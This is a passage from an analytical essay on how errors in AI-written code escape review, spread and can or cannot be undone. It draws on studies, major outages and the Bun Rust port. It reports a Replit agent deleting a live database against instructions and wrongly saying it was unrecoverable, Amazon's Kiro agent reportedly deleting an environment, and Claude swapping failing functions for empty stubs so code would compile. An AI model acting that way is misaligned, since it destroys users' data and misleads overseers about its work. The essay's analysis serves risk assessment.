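Across all models and settings, reviewers still rejected wrong changes more often than right ones, in 205 of 495 reviews compared with 27 of 315. Shen and colleagues found that the stronger tests reject about one in six passing changes to Django. If a reviewer with these average rates screened the passing changes, about one in nine of those it accepted would still fail the stronger tests. A review by Opus cost about nine cents on average, so the firm loses little by running one, but it would lose much more if its programmers then stopped checking the changes themselves.

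The doubt about the 32 wrong changes applies here too, since a reviewer may have been right to accept a change that did everything the problem report asked for. When those 32 are excluded, the study no longer shows that more effort makes any of the models a better reviewer.

### What people do with more code to review

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who use agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Several relied on test results instead of reading the code. One thought that people could treat the code as "a complete black box", as long as humans took full responsibility for the tests and made sure the specification captured what was wanted.

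Another developer gave two agents the same task and trusted the result more when they agreed. Models often share wrong answers, so agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A third had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Seventeen interviews can't show how common these habits are, but the interviewees were experienced and worked mostly at well-resourced firms. All of these shortcuts save effort by making one check depend on another, so the checks can miss the same errors.

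Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*. Reviewers did push back on changes, but not just because AI had written them. They cared most about whether someone had explained the change, kept it small, tested it beyond the automatic checks and would take responsibility for it afterwards. When those things were missing, the reviewer had to do the work the author had skipped.

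Rahman and colleagues also summarise studies of code review on GitHub. One found that many AI-written pull requests receive no review. Another, of 278,790 review conversations, found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that the AI-written code had more errors or that nobody had explained it well.

The time before merging varies just as much. In *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), maintainers merged 57% of agents' changes meant to speed up code and 65% of people's. Half of the agents' merged changes went in within about two minutes, compared with 2.65 hours for people's. Two minutes is too short to carefully review anything complicated, although the person who merged the change may have been watching the agent work.

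Merge rates are a poor guide to error rates. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 pull requests in which agents tried to fix something. Failing tests and incomplete fixes were common among those that maintainers didn't merge, but so were timing and workflow problems unrelated to the code.

If reviewers were overwhelmed, more errors should get through, and some of them should later show up as reverts. In a July 2026 study of AI-assisted programming by He and colleagues, separate from the Cursor study, the amount of work merged by 802 developers rose to about twice its baseline. The share of submitted changes that were merged stayed flat, as did the share of merged changes that were later reverted.

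The flat revert rate counts against the idea that review breaks down when the volume doubles, at least for errors that people notice and revert. But with twice as much merged work, it still means about twice as many reverts. The flat merge rate is harder to interpret, because reviewers may have checked twice as much code with the same care, or they may have approved the usual share of it after a quicker look. In the second case, each merged change would be more likely to contain a latent error.

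Much of the extra code may also get stuck before it reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Careful checking could explain part of the gap, and Chen and Stratton found that changes waited longer to merge. But a release can contain any number of changes. If coding activity rose by 180% and all of it ended up in releases, each release would contain about twice as much new work as before, and whoever approves it would have about twice as much to check.

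## How a code error spreads, and when it can be undone

Once an error has escaped, its severity depends largely on its reach and reversibility. *Reach*, which engineers also call the "blast radius", is how many users, systems or records the error can affect before someone stops it. *Reversibility* is whether people can undo the harm as well as the code change. The shop's wrong `>` has a small reach because it affects only orders of exactly €100, and the shop can refund those customers once it finds them. An equally small error in software that carries the email of whole governments reaches far more people.

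### A latent error meets its trigger

Many serious failures begin when a program handles a minor problem badly. Suppose the web shop's payment provider doesn't respond for a few seconds. The shop's code should mark the order as unpaid and try again. If the programmer left that part empty, the program may carry on as though the customer had paid, and the warehouse ships the goods. Ordinary tests can miss this mistake because the payment provider always responds during testing.

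In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five systems for storing and processing data. They called a failure catastrophic if most or all users lost service or data, so the term covers much milder events than ruin or deaths. They traced 92% of the catastrophic failures to bad handling of errors that weren't fatal in themselves. Many of the mistakes were trivial. Some of the error-handling code was empty or still contained a programmer's note such as "TODO".

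These systems usually run on many machines, but Yuan and colleagues could reproduce almost all the failures with three or fewer. The failures usually occurred only after several inputs in a particular order. They concluded that simple tests of the error-handling code would have prevented most of the catastrophic failures, even if the tester didn't understand the system's design. They also built a checker for mistakes in this code, which found 143 new bugs and bad practices that developers confirmed or fixed.

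This supports the tolerable case to some extent. Even the worst failures can come from simple errors, and an AI can write dull tests of error handling as readily as any others. But the study is from 2014, so it doesn't show whether AI makes these mistakes more or less often than people do. It is also easier to identify the missing test after a failure than before it.

The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 and 13 November 2026 needed a rarer combination of events. Connections to Microsoft 365, which includes the company's email, Teams chat and Office programs, pass through gateway servers. In July, Microsoft's engineers changed the software on those servers to fix an earlier problem, but the change contained an error. According to Microsoft's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, the company introduced the change in stages over several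 weeks, and it then ran worldwide for more than three months without visible problems.

The error involved a lock, which lets only one task at a time use some part of the system while the others wait. Under certain loads, so many tasks queued for the lock that the server stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, where more tasks can compete at once. Microsoft had run its load tests mainly on weaker machines with fewer cores.

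IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* summarises the final report, which lists the other events needed to cause the outage. At 1:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing problem in the eastern United States made Teams switch automatically to the gateway that also serves Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service at the time. About 15 hours later, North American traffic reached its daily peak and the servers began to fail. Microsoft says the missing capacity would not have caused an outage by itself.

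### Healthy servers take on the load

When a server stops responding, Microsoft's systems send its traffic to servers that still work. This normally keeps a service running, but on 12 November it gave the remaining servers more of the load that had made the first ones fail, so they failed too. If traffic spreads evenly, losing 14% of the servers gives each remaining one about 16% more load, and losing 80% gives each one five times its normal load. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive. The traffic then moved to other regions and overloaded servers there.

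Redirecting traffic works if servers fail independently, as they do when a disk breaks. Here the servers shared faulty software, so the spares had the same weakness as the servers they replaced. Microsoft also had barriers between groups of servers to contain such a failure, but a separate fault kept them from working. In the final report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft issues 'Code Red' after huge global outage*, the company concluded that its "regional failure zones are too large".

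Engineers took about three hours to establish that the problem was missing servers rather than a surge in traffic. They then had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the fix, restart it again and return it to the pool, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). At first, the traffic that had built up overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back. The active outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes.

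Accounts of the cause changed over the following days. While the outage was still going on, Hindustan Times reported that healthy servers had begun to fail automatic health checks, which was a symptom rather than the cause. Microsoft then blamed "an earlier network capacity upgrade" that a recent network change had exposed, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Only the later reports trace the outage to the July fix, and they disagree about why 14% of capacity was missing. The preliminary report attributes this to an unrelated issue, and the final report attributes it to routine work on a new version.

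Hindustan Times also suggested, without evidence, that AI-written code might have caused the outage. Microsoft has repeatedly said that neither AI agents nor AI tools caused it. Outsiders can't verify this, because only Microsoft can check the full history of the July fix. The outage is good evidence of how much damage one error can do, whoever wrote it, but it isn't evidence that AI-written code is worse than human code.

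According to The Korea Times' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026), an internal memo quotes Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who explained the outage in public, as saying that the component had been through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". IBTimes UK takes this as a comment on the component's history, but it could also mean that a single day had used up ten years' allowance of downtime. One day of downtime in ten years is an average availability of 99.97%, which sounds excellent but would include this outage.

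### One error, many firms

An error can reach many firms at once if they all depend on the same software. In July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers and disabled about 8.5 million of them, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Outage*. CrowdStrike says it withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did little for computers that had already received it. They crashed whenever they started, so most couldn't download a correction, and staff had to fix them one at a time.

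In October 2025, automatic processes at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, got out of step and left an address record empty. Amazon later explained that this made DynamoDB, one of its databases, unreachable across its Virginia region. Other AWS services and customers' programs that relied on the database also failed. The outage may have caused hundreds of millions of dollars in losses, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*.

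How far an error spreads therefore depends less on its size than on how many programs rely on the faulty part. In June 2025, the part of Google Cloud that authorises every request crashed because it tried to use a value that didn't exist. This mistake, one of the most common in programming, disrupted 76 services, according to California Compute's list of outages. In *Why Localized Failures Go Global*, Hicks and Collins analyse another Microsoft 365 outage, on 2 April, in which a local infrastructure problem disrupted the service around the world.

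Shared libraries spread errors in the same way. If 10,000 shops use the discount rule from one library, one wrong `>` overcharges customers in all of them. But more people are likely to notice the error, and the library's maintainers can correct it once for everyone who installs the new version. When each shop has its own code, a mistake affects only that shop, but different mistakes in different shops can't all be fixed with one update.

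AI could change how coding errors spread. Tran and colleagues found that AI-generated C++ at Google called libraries less often than human-written C++ did. If that is true elsewhere, fewer programs may share each faulty library. But many firms use the same few AI models, and a model that tends to make a particular mistake could repeat it in thousands of separate programs. Each program would then have to be repaired separately, and there might be no record that their code came from the same model. It is still unclear whether this happens often enough to matter.

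### Wrong data moves on

An error can also spread without anyone installing the faulty code, because other programs use its output without checking it. When the shop charges €100 instead of €90, the wrong amount goes into the invoice, the accounts, the customer's loyalty points and eventually the tax return, even if the programs that produce those records work correctly. Correcting the `>` prevents new wrong records but leaves the old ones in all four places.

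Backups are of limited help. Suppose the shop keeps them for 30 days and discovers the error after 60. Every backup now contains wrong records. Even if an older one existed, restoring it would erase 60 days of genuine orders. If the shop stored what each customer put in the basket, however, it can recalculate the prices and correct each record. How well a firm can recover therefore depends heavily on whether it kept the original data as well as the results calculated from it.

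A configuration change can look harmless because it adds no new code, but it can make existing code behave in ways that nobody has tested. In October 2025, a faulty configuration change in Azure Front Door, which delivers customers' websites and other services around the world, started an outage of nearly nine hours in Microsoft's cloud business. According to InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025), the change disrupted Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customers' websites.

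### An attacker looks for the trigger

When a bug is triggered only by accident, its rarity offers some protection. If it appears once in a billion ordinary requests, a small firm may never see it. But an attacker who knows about the bug can send the triggering request on the first attempt, then send it to every other firm that runs the same code. The probability that ordinary use will trigger a vulnerability is therefore almost useless for predicting how often it will cause harm.

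Errors in defences can also make an attack worse. In July 2024, attackers flooded Microsoft's cloud with traffic. According to ITPro's *Microsoft says latest outage was caused by cyber attack*, Microsoft said an error in how it had implemented its defences seemed to have amplified the attack instead of reducing it.

A correction can also help attackers. When a software maker publishes one, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then exploit it at firms that haven't installed the correction yet. Firms therefore hurry to install security patches, and this hurry was a large part of the second big software story of November 2026.

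### The patching wave of November 2026

Within days of the Microsoft outage, flights across the United States stopped, banking services at JPMorgan Chase went down, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had outages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). On 17 November, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, offered an explanation that he considered preliminary. He said AI was finding vulnerabilities in huge numbers of systems at once, which pressured firms and agencies to patch them immediately. He did not say which systems.

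A spokesperson for his office told Fortune that botched patches were linked to the NSA and bank outages, according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini also cites a newspaper report that bank chiefs and the NSA had told Congress the same thing. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, likewise attributed the outages to institutions patching and upgrading old systems.

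The institutions' public accounts only partly support the patching explanation. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* reports that the NSA said service had temporarily worsened during scheduled routine maintenance. This fits the account from Warner's office, since firms often install patches during maintenance, but the NSA didn't mention AI. The Federal Aviation Administration blamed a flood of data on its network, possibly from a site where a contractor was installing a router. WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* (2026) reports that Warner said there was no evidence that AI-related problems had grounded the flights. The patching explanation is therefore plausible for the NSA and the banks, but it does not explain all of the week's outages.

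T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, told the Los Angeles Times that so many failures in such a short time were unlikely to be a coincidence, and suggested that the affected systems shared a vendor, update or dependency, such as AI. But firms that rush for the same reason can make separate mistakes in the same week. Journalists also cover outages more closely after a very large one, which makes a cluster look denser.

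#### More changes at the same risk

Warner said organisations used to find a potential vulnerability once a week or once a month, but AI agents now find hundreds. According to Forlini, Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 contractors patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Patching so many flaws could cause more outages even if every patch were as good as before.

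If one patch in 1,000 causes an outage, a bank that goes from 50 patches a year to 5,000 should expect five outages a year instead of one every 20 years. If hurried testing doubles the risk per patch, the bank should expect ten a year.

The bank may still be right to install the patches. Suppose an outage costs $2 million and a break-in through an unpatched flaw costs $100 million. At the original risk of one in 1,000, the expected cost of outages is $2,000 per patch, so a patch is worth installing if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than one in 50,000. For all 5,000 patches, outages cost $10 million a year. The bank comes out ahead if the patches prevent more than one break-in every ten years, although customers will notice only the five outages a year.

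Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance made a similar argument to Forlini. He admitted that staff can't always test every update fully, but compared the outages to closing a bridge to repair a crack. He expects discoveries to peak and then fall as firms fix the underlying flaws. That is reasonable for a fixed stock of old code, but programmers and AI agents are also writing new code. If they add vulnerabilities faster than others remove them, the peak will come later or never.

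In Warner's account, AI found the vulnerabilities and people struggled to install the patches safely, so none of this shows that AI wrote bad patches. Amit Shah, who heads an AI company, told Forlini that an AI tool "may not know what else breaks when you fix it", and the person who approves the patch may not know either. This problem with checking changes would exist even if people had written every patch.

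Delaying the updates does not necessarily help. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), an Azure outage that ended on 1 October 2026 began after Microsoft had temporarily stopped updating a group of gateways. Microsoft had designed the updates to roll out gradually, but when the restriction expired, many of them resumed at nearly the same time. Large numbers of gateways then restarted and requested their settings, and an earlier change had made those requests slower to process.

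### What staged release can and can't catch

Microsoft says it releases changes to its login service in stages, through five groups, or "rings", over several days. A change goes first to test machines without customer data, then to Microsoft's own staff, and then to customers.

A staged release limits an error's reach only if the error causes a failure and somebody notices before the change moves to the next stage. Suppose an error makes the price slightly wrong in one order in 10,000. If the first stage handles 500 orders, there is a 95% chance that the error won't appear at all. It will almost certainly appear in a second stage of 50,000 orders, but it will affect only about five of them, and people may not notice five slightly wrong prices.

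Releasing code to a small group first can't reveal some errors, such as those that appear only when the whole system is busy. These may require a combination of traffic, hardware and missing capacity that doesn't occur during the release. Several weeks of gradual release did not reveal the error in Microsoft's gateways. Testing under deliberately heavy load, on the newest machines and with some servers switched off, would have been a better way to look for it than a slower release.

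The software that manages the stages can be faulty too. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* reports that in 2020 a latent error in Microsoft's release system sent an update to all five rings at once. Microsoft tried to undo the update within minutes, but the same error had corrupted the data that the automatic rollback needed. The staged release and the rollback seemed to be separate safeguards, but both depended on that data. Engineers had to undo the update by hand, which took much longer.

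Staged release also conflicts with urgent patching. In a memo described by The Korea Times, Microsoft executive Jason Henderson complained that one urgent fix had taken five to six days to reach everyone. He wants the most urgent security fixes to go from detection to safe worldwide deployment in an hour. If Microsoft sent such a fix through five rings in that time, each ring would have at most 12 minutes to reveal a problem, which is long enough to notice a crash but not an error that appears only at the daily peak. Sending a security change to everyone quickly is dangerous, as CrowdStrike's update showed, but each day of delay leaves customers open to attack.

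### Rollbacks and feature switches

A rollback, or revert, works best when the change is recent and engineers can easily identify it. On 1 March 2025, users began reporting trouble with Outlook at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, and Microsoft confirmed at 7:02 p.m. that it had restored service by reverting a code change. The outage lasted about three and a half hours, compared with nearly 24 hours for one in November 2026.

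The difference was partly the age of the error. Lamanna said that because the error was several months old, Microsoft's usual rollback tools could not quickly remove it, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. Old changes are generally hard to revert because engineers have to find them among all the later changes, and later code may depend on them. Microsoft's engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour. To save time, they applied it to large blocks of servers, sometimes more than half a region at once, which was less cautious than a normal release.

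A *feature switch*, also called a feature flag, is faster still. The old and new code both stay in the program, and a setting controls which one runs. If the new discount rule goes wrong, the shop can return to the old one in seconds without a new release. The switch can also turn the new code on for one percent of visitors, which makes a staged release easier.

Ten switches, each on or off, allow 1,024 combinations, and nobody tests them all. Teams therefore usually delete a switch, along with the old code, once the new code seems to work. If an error appears three months later, the team may have no switch left to turn off. Keeping switches longer would help in such cases but leave more old code to maintain and more combinations that could fail.

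Govind Rammurthy, who heads a security company, told Hindustan Times that no configuration change should reach production unless the firm can reverse it within minutes. The July fix shows a weakness in this rule. Microsoft might well have been able to reverse the fix within minutes during its first week, in which case the fix would have passed. A better test would be whether the firm can still reverse a change months later, when most latent errors with rare triggers will appear.

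Recovery also depends on whether anyone understands the system. Microsoft's staff exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats during the outage, and a manager wrote that diagnostic data was scattered across many tools. Hindustan Times connects such problems with "comprehension debt", the gap that grows when AI agents produce code faster than engineers can understand it. This worry is sensible because engineers who have never read the code will probably take longer to find an old error. But Microsoft's difficulties are not evidence of it, since large firms already had systems that no single person understood long before AI agents existed.

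Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller and divide up gateway capacity. Smaller zones wouldn't prevent the next latent error, but they would limit the damage even if nobody could predict where the error was. Similarly, a firm that can't tell which of its AI-written changes contain a serious error can still limit how far any of them reaches.

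### Harm that a revert leaves in place

Microsoft's software failed for almost a day in November, but very little email was lost because other mail systems keep a copy of any message they can't deliver and try again. During the outage, Microsoft extended the retry period from 24 to 48 hours. The active outage ended ten minutes before the original limit, but clearing the backlog took longer. Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages, although some messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired.

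People outside Microsoft could not recover everything. According to IBTimes Australia, the outage affected hundreds of hospitals, doctors' practices and community services in Britain's National Health Service. Some cancelled operations, and the outage disrupted urgent referrals, including for cancer. Even if a hospital reschedules an operation, the patient has still lost time. The Anderson Economic Group estimated the total losses at about $7 billion, which would be about $16 for each of the roughly 430 million people who use Microsoft 365. A patient whose operation was cancelled was harmed much more than that average suggests, even if $16 each sounds tolerable.

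Deleted data may be recoverable if there is a recent copy that the faulty program couldn't also delete. A firm that stores its backups in the same account as its live data may lose both to one mistaken command. Firms should also practise restoring their backups, because an untested backup may not work.

Whether a leak can be undone depends on what leaked. If a program exposes a password or an access key, the firm can replace it and disable the old one, though an attacker may already have used it. Nobody can replace a patient's medical history. This is why Karpathy's example of leaked Social Security numbers is more worrying than a crash, even if changing one line of code would stop either failure.

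Payments are somewhere in between. A card company can often reverse a wrong charge, and the shop can refund its €10. If a payroll program sends a salary to the wrong account, the employer can ask for it back, but the recipient may have spent it. Errors in software that controls machines are the hardest to undo. If such software gives a patient ten times the right dose, engineers can correct the program before it treats anyone else, but the correction doesn't help the patient who received the overdose.

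### When an agent's action is the mistake

Even if the code it has written is flawless, an AI agent can also cause harm while it works, by running a command that deletes files, changes a live database or switches off a server. Such a command takes effect at once. It usually skips the steps between a code change and its release, so a reviewer doesn't see it first, and there may be no small group of users to test it on.

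In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people build software by describing it, had deleted his live database even though he had told it not to make any changes. He recovered the data, despite a message from the agent that he couldn't restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. This can work even if the model doesn't become more reliable, because an agent without access to the live database can't delete it.

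A second case is more disputed. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that AWS had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI error, because an engineer had broader permissions than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It said the interruption affected a single cost-tracking service in one region.

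Both accounts could be right, since the agent decided to delete the environment and its permissions allowed it to. A person with the same permissions might also have made a mistake, but Amazon's answer doesn't show that a person would have deleted the environment. A fair comparison would require knowing how often agents and engineers with the same access do something destructive.

These incidents are harms of using agents to program, but they shouldn't count toward the error rate of AI-written code, since better code would not have prevented either of them. Reviewing the finished code, however carefully, can't restore a database the agent has already deleted. A firm can instead give the agent a copy of the data, require a person to approve deletions, and keep backups where the agent has no access.

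It is harder to separate errors in code from errors in decisions when an agent writes a script that changes the database and then runs it. A mistake in the script is an error in code, and a reviewer could find it. If the script correctly deletes a table that should have stayed, the mistake is in the decision to run it. In either case, the firm can test the script on a copy of the database first.

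Microsoft now plans to use AI agents to help its engineers diagnose failures. An agent that only reads server records can still mislead people with a wrong diagnosis, but one that can also restart servers could act on the diagnosis before anyone has checked it.

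## Which parts of programming fall on each side

Before anyone writes a piece of code, a firm can ask whether someone would soon notice an error in it, whether people could undo the harm, and how far the error could spread before someone stopped it.

Of the three questions, whether people can undo the harm matters most. If the harm is grave and permanent, an error is unacceptable even when it is found quickly and affects few people. A radiation machine that overdoses one patient can do permanent harm even if the staff notice within a minute. If people can undo the harm, how serious it is depends mostly on how soon they find the error and how many people it affects. An online shop that shows the wrong font on every page affects all its customers, but someone sees the mistake within the hour and nobody loses anything.

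The table takes common kinds of programming work in their usual setting and sorts them by the worst harm an error can plausibly do. Most errors in work labeled "catastrophic" will do far less harm than that.

| Kind of work | Usual side | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Throwaway scripts | Tolerable | The author runs the script once and looks at the result. A script that can delete files should run on a copy. |
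| Prototypes | Tolerable | A few testers use invented data, so there is little to lose until real customers arrive. |
| Page layout | Tolerable | Anyone can see a misplaced menu, and a revert restores it completely. |
| Internal reports | Depends on who acts on them | A wrong total looks like a right one. It does little harm until somebody spends money because of it. |
| Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) under good tests | Tolerable | The old code shows what the new code should do and can replace it again. Behaviour without a test is the weak point. |
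| Database migrations (changes to how a system stores its data) | Catastrophic if they can destroy the only copy of vital records | One mistake can alter every record, and reverting the code doesn't bring the data back. A backup that the firm has practised restoring makes many migrations tolerable. |
| Login and permissions | Catastrophic where they protect many people's private data | People rarely report that they can see too much, and nobody can take back a leak. |
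| Payments | Depends on the amounts and the recipients | A shop can refund a wrong charge. A large transfer to a stranger may be gone. |
| Cryptography | Catastrophic where it protects many people's secrets | Badly encrypted messages still arrive and open normally. Attackers may have kept copies, which a later correction doesn't protect. |
| Concurrent code (tasks that run at the same time and share data) | Depends on what the system does | The error may need rare timing, so tests pass. It might freeze a photo app or let two people withdraw the same money. |
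| Infrastructure settings | Depends on how much relies on them | One setting can reach every server at once. Engineers can often reverse it quickly, but not if it also locks them out. |
| Medical and flight software | Catastrophic | An error can injure or kill, and a correction helps only the next patient or passenger. |

### One line or half a million

None of these reasons mentions how hard the code is to write or how long it is. Suppose the web shop shows an order only to the customer who placed it, using this check:

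`if user.id == order.customer_id:`

An agent that tidies up the login code might replace it with a shorter one:

`if user.is_logged_in:`

A test that opens a customer's own order passes with either line, and so does a test that checks that visitors without an account are turned away. But with the shorter line, any customer could read the name and address on everyone else's orders by changing the order number in the page's web address. The shop would keep running normally, and the customers whose addresses leaked wouldn't know.

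A far larger change was much easier to check. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, has over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published that July, Sumner (2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and that the translation took 11 days from start to merge. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he is describing his employer's product.

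He wanted to switch from Zig to Rust because of memory errors. In Zig, programmers have to release memory themselves, and Bun's code sometimes failed to do so or released the same memory twice. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run.

Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three of the 1,448 files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece, and at least two others looked for faults, seeing the change but not the writer's reasoning. At first, copies overwrote each other's work, and when Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced functions that didn't compile with stand-ins that did nothing. He changed the instructions rather than correcting the code by hand.

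The old version of Bun could serve as the standard for correct behavior, so nobody had to decide what the new one should do. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they worked on both versions. On one Linux system, the tests made about 1.39 million comparisons. Sumner merged the port once all the tests passed on six platforms, and he checked that none had been skipped.

### What went wrong with Bun afterwards

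By July, Bun's developers knew of 19 regressions, things that worked before a change and stopped working after it, and had fixed them all. There was about one for every 28,000 lines of the original code. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust removes from the finished program, so the feature worked in the version programmers use for debugging but broke in the one users get.

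In another case, Claude left a temporary number in the code that cut the limit on long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The lower limit also exposed an old mistake carried over from the Zig code. The Rust version crashed at that point, which users would at least notice, whereas the Zig version on Mac and Linux could have overwritten neighbouring memory without warning. The mildest regression Sumner describes displayed the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".

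More regressions appeared after the first stable release, version 1.4.0. *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026), which Sumner published under that username on 4 September 2026, lists fixes for 202 issues and labels at least 15 of them as repairs of regressions in 1.4.0. These regressions can't all be blamed on the port, because Bun's notes for version 1.4 also list many new features and more than 2,900 fixed issues. Most of the 15 caused an error message or an obvious malfunction. For example, Bun failed to delete a folder, or timed out too early on network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less. None of the descriptions mentions leaked data.

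The next update, version 1.4.1, was routine but introduced a subtler error than any of these. Among other things, Bun packages other people's programs for release, including programs its developers have never seen. According to Bun's notes for version 1.4.2, the earlier version could give two variables in such a program the same name. Sometimes the program then failed to load, but it could also run and compute wrong values, which is the hardest kind of error to notice.

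The port's effect on security is less clear. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (kt3k, 2026) lists 36 security issues that Bun patched in the week of the merge, but does not give the number that the port caused. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (abhay-byte, 2026) describes a bug report from the same week about code that Rust treated as safe but that could leave references to memory no longer in use. Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 places marked `unsafe`, where programmers take over some of the compiler's safety checks. Sumner estimates that about 4% of the Rust code is inside `unsafe` blocks, and expects some to remain because Bun relies on C and C++ libraries.

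Prisma, a company that runs the port in production, found that the port behaved better than the old release under the conditions Prisma cares about. It also says that the unsafe code still needs an audit and the translated code still needs review. The regressions found so far look tolerable because users could go back to the old version. A vulnerability that attackers found first would be harder to tolerate in a program as widely used as Bun.

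### Three programs that nobody edits

In the following cases the code stays the same, and the risk rises because somebody puts it to a new use.

#### The spreadsheet that feeds a budget

A hospital analyst asks an AI for a script that adds up each department's invoices. The script skips any row whose amount it can't read as a number. All the amounts are plain numbers, so the totals are right. The analyst knows roughly what the totals should be and uses them only for an overview, so a mistake would only waste a few minutes.

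The next year, the finance office starts using the totals to set budgets. A supplier starts to write "€1,200" instead of "1200", and the script leaves out that supplier's invoices without a warning. Radiology has spent €2 million, but the spreadsheet shows €1.76 million, so that becomes its budget for the following year. If it spends at the same rate, it runs out of money in mid-November.

By then, other departments have spent the missing €240,000. The analyst might have noticed the low total, but the finance staff had never seen the invoices. The script should have stopped when it couldn't read a row. The finance staff could also have compared the total with the payments in the hospital's accounts, which takes minutes and requires no reading of code.

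#### The prototype that goes live

A founder vibe-codes a booking app for physiotherapists and fills it with invented patients. The web address for appointment 17 ends in 17, and anyone who changes that to 18 sees the next appointment, including the patient's complaint. As long as the patients are invented, this flaw harms nobody and may not be worth an afternoon's work to fix.

Then a clinic likes the demo and uploads 3,000 patient records so that its staff can try the app on Monday. The same flaw now exposes real medical histories. The app still does everything the staff expect, so using it doesn't reveal the problem. If the founder reviews only code changes, the upload won't prompt a review. The review should come before the upload, and the app should be unable to accept real patient records until somebody has tested who can see them.

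#### The analysis with a believable result

A student tests whether a drug lowers blood pressure, with 100 patients in each group. The true average at the end is 140 in both, so the drug does nothing. But four patients in the drug group missed their last appointment, and the clinic's software recorded their blood pressure as 0. The student's AI-written script includes the zeros and gets an average of 134.4 for the drug group, so the drug seems to lower blood pressure by 5.6 points.

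If half the group had missed the appointment, the average would have been 70, and everyone would have looked for a mistake. A difference of 5.6 points is believable, and it is what the student hoped to find. Nobody can check it against the right answer, because the study was meant to find it. If the student only uses the script to decide what to examine next, the error wastes some time. But once the result is published, other researchers may build on it and doctors may prescribe the drug.

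People made such mistakes long before AI wrote code. In 2006 the structural biologist Geoffrey Chang and his colleagues retracted five papers on the shapes of proteins because one of their own programs had reversed a sign in the data, producing wrong structures that looked convincing enough to publish.

Researchers can test a script like the student's on made-up data with a known answer, such as two identical groups with a few missing readings. A second person could also write the analysis without seeing the first version. Either check takes more work than reading the script, but far less than repeating the study.

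### How safety engineers draw the line

Engineers who build aircraft, cars and medical devices sort their software by how much harm a failure could cause. The more serious the harm, the more evidence they must produce that the software works.

For aircraft, the standard DO-178C has five levels. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, typically an accident with many deaths, and Level E is for software with no effect on safety. The standard sets 71 objectives for Level A, 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E. Some concern how thoroughly tests exercise the code. Suppose the web shop's discount had to meet them, and the program contained this condition:

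`if total >= 100 and not has_coupon:`

At Level C, the tests must run every line, and one order of €150 without a coupon might be enough. Level B also requires a test in which the condition is false, such as a €50 order without a coupon. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had forgotten the coupon check. At Level A, the tests must also show that each part of the condition can change the result by itself. That requires a third test, a €150 order with a coupon, which would fail if the coupon check were missing.

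ISO 26262, the standard for cars, classifies each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how common the driving situation is, and how hard it would be for the driver to avoid the harm. The classes run from A to D, and hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. A hazard gets a D only if all three factors have the worst rating, and a C if any one of them is a step better. A hazard that could kill may therefore fall in a lower class if drivers can usually avoid the harm.

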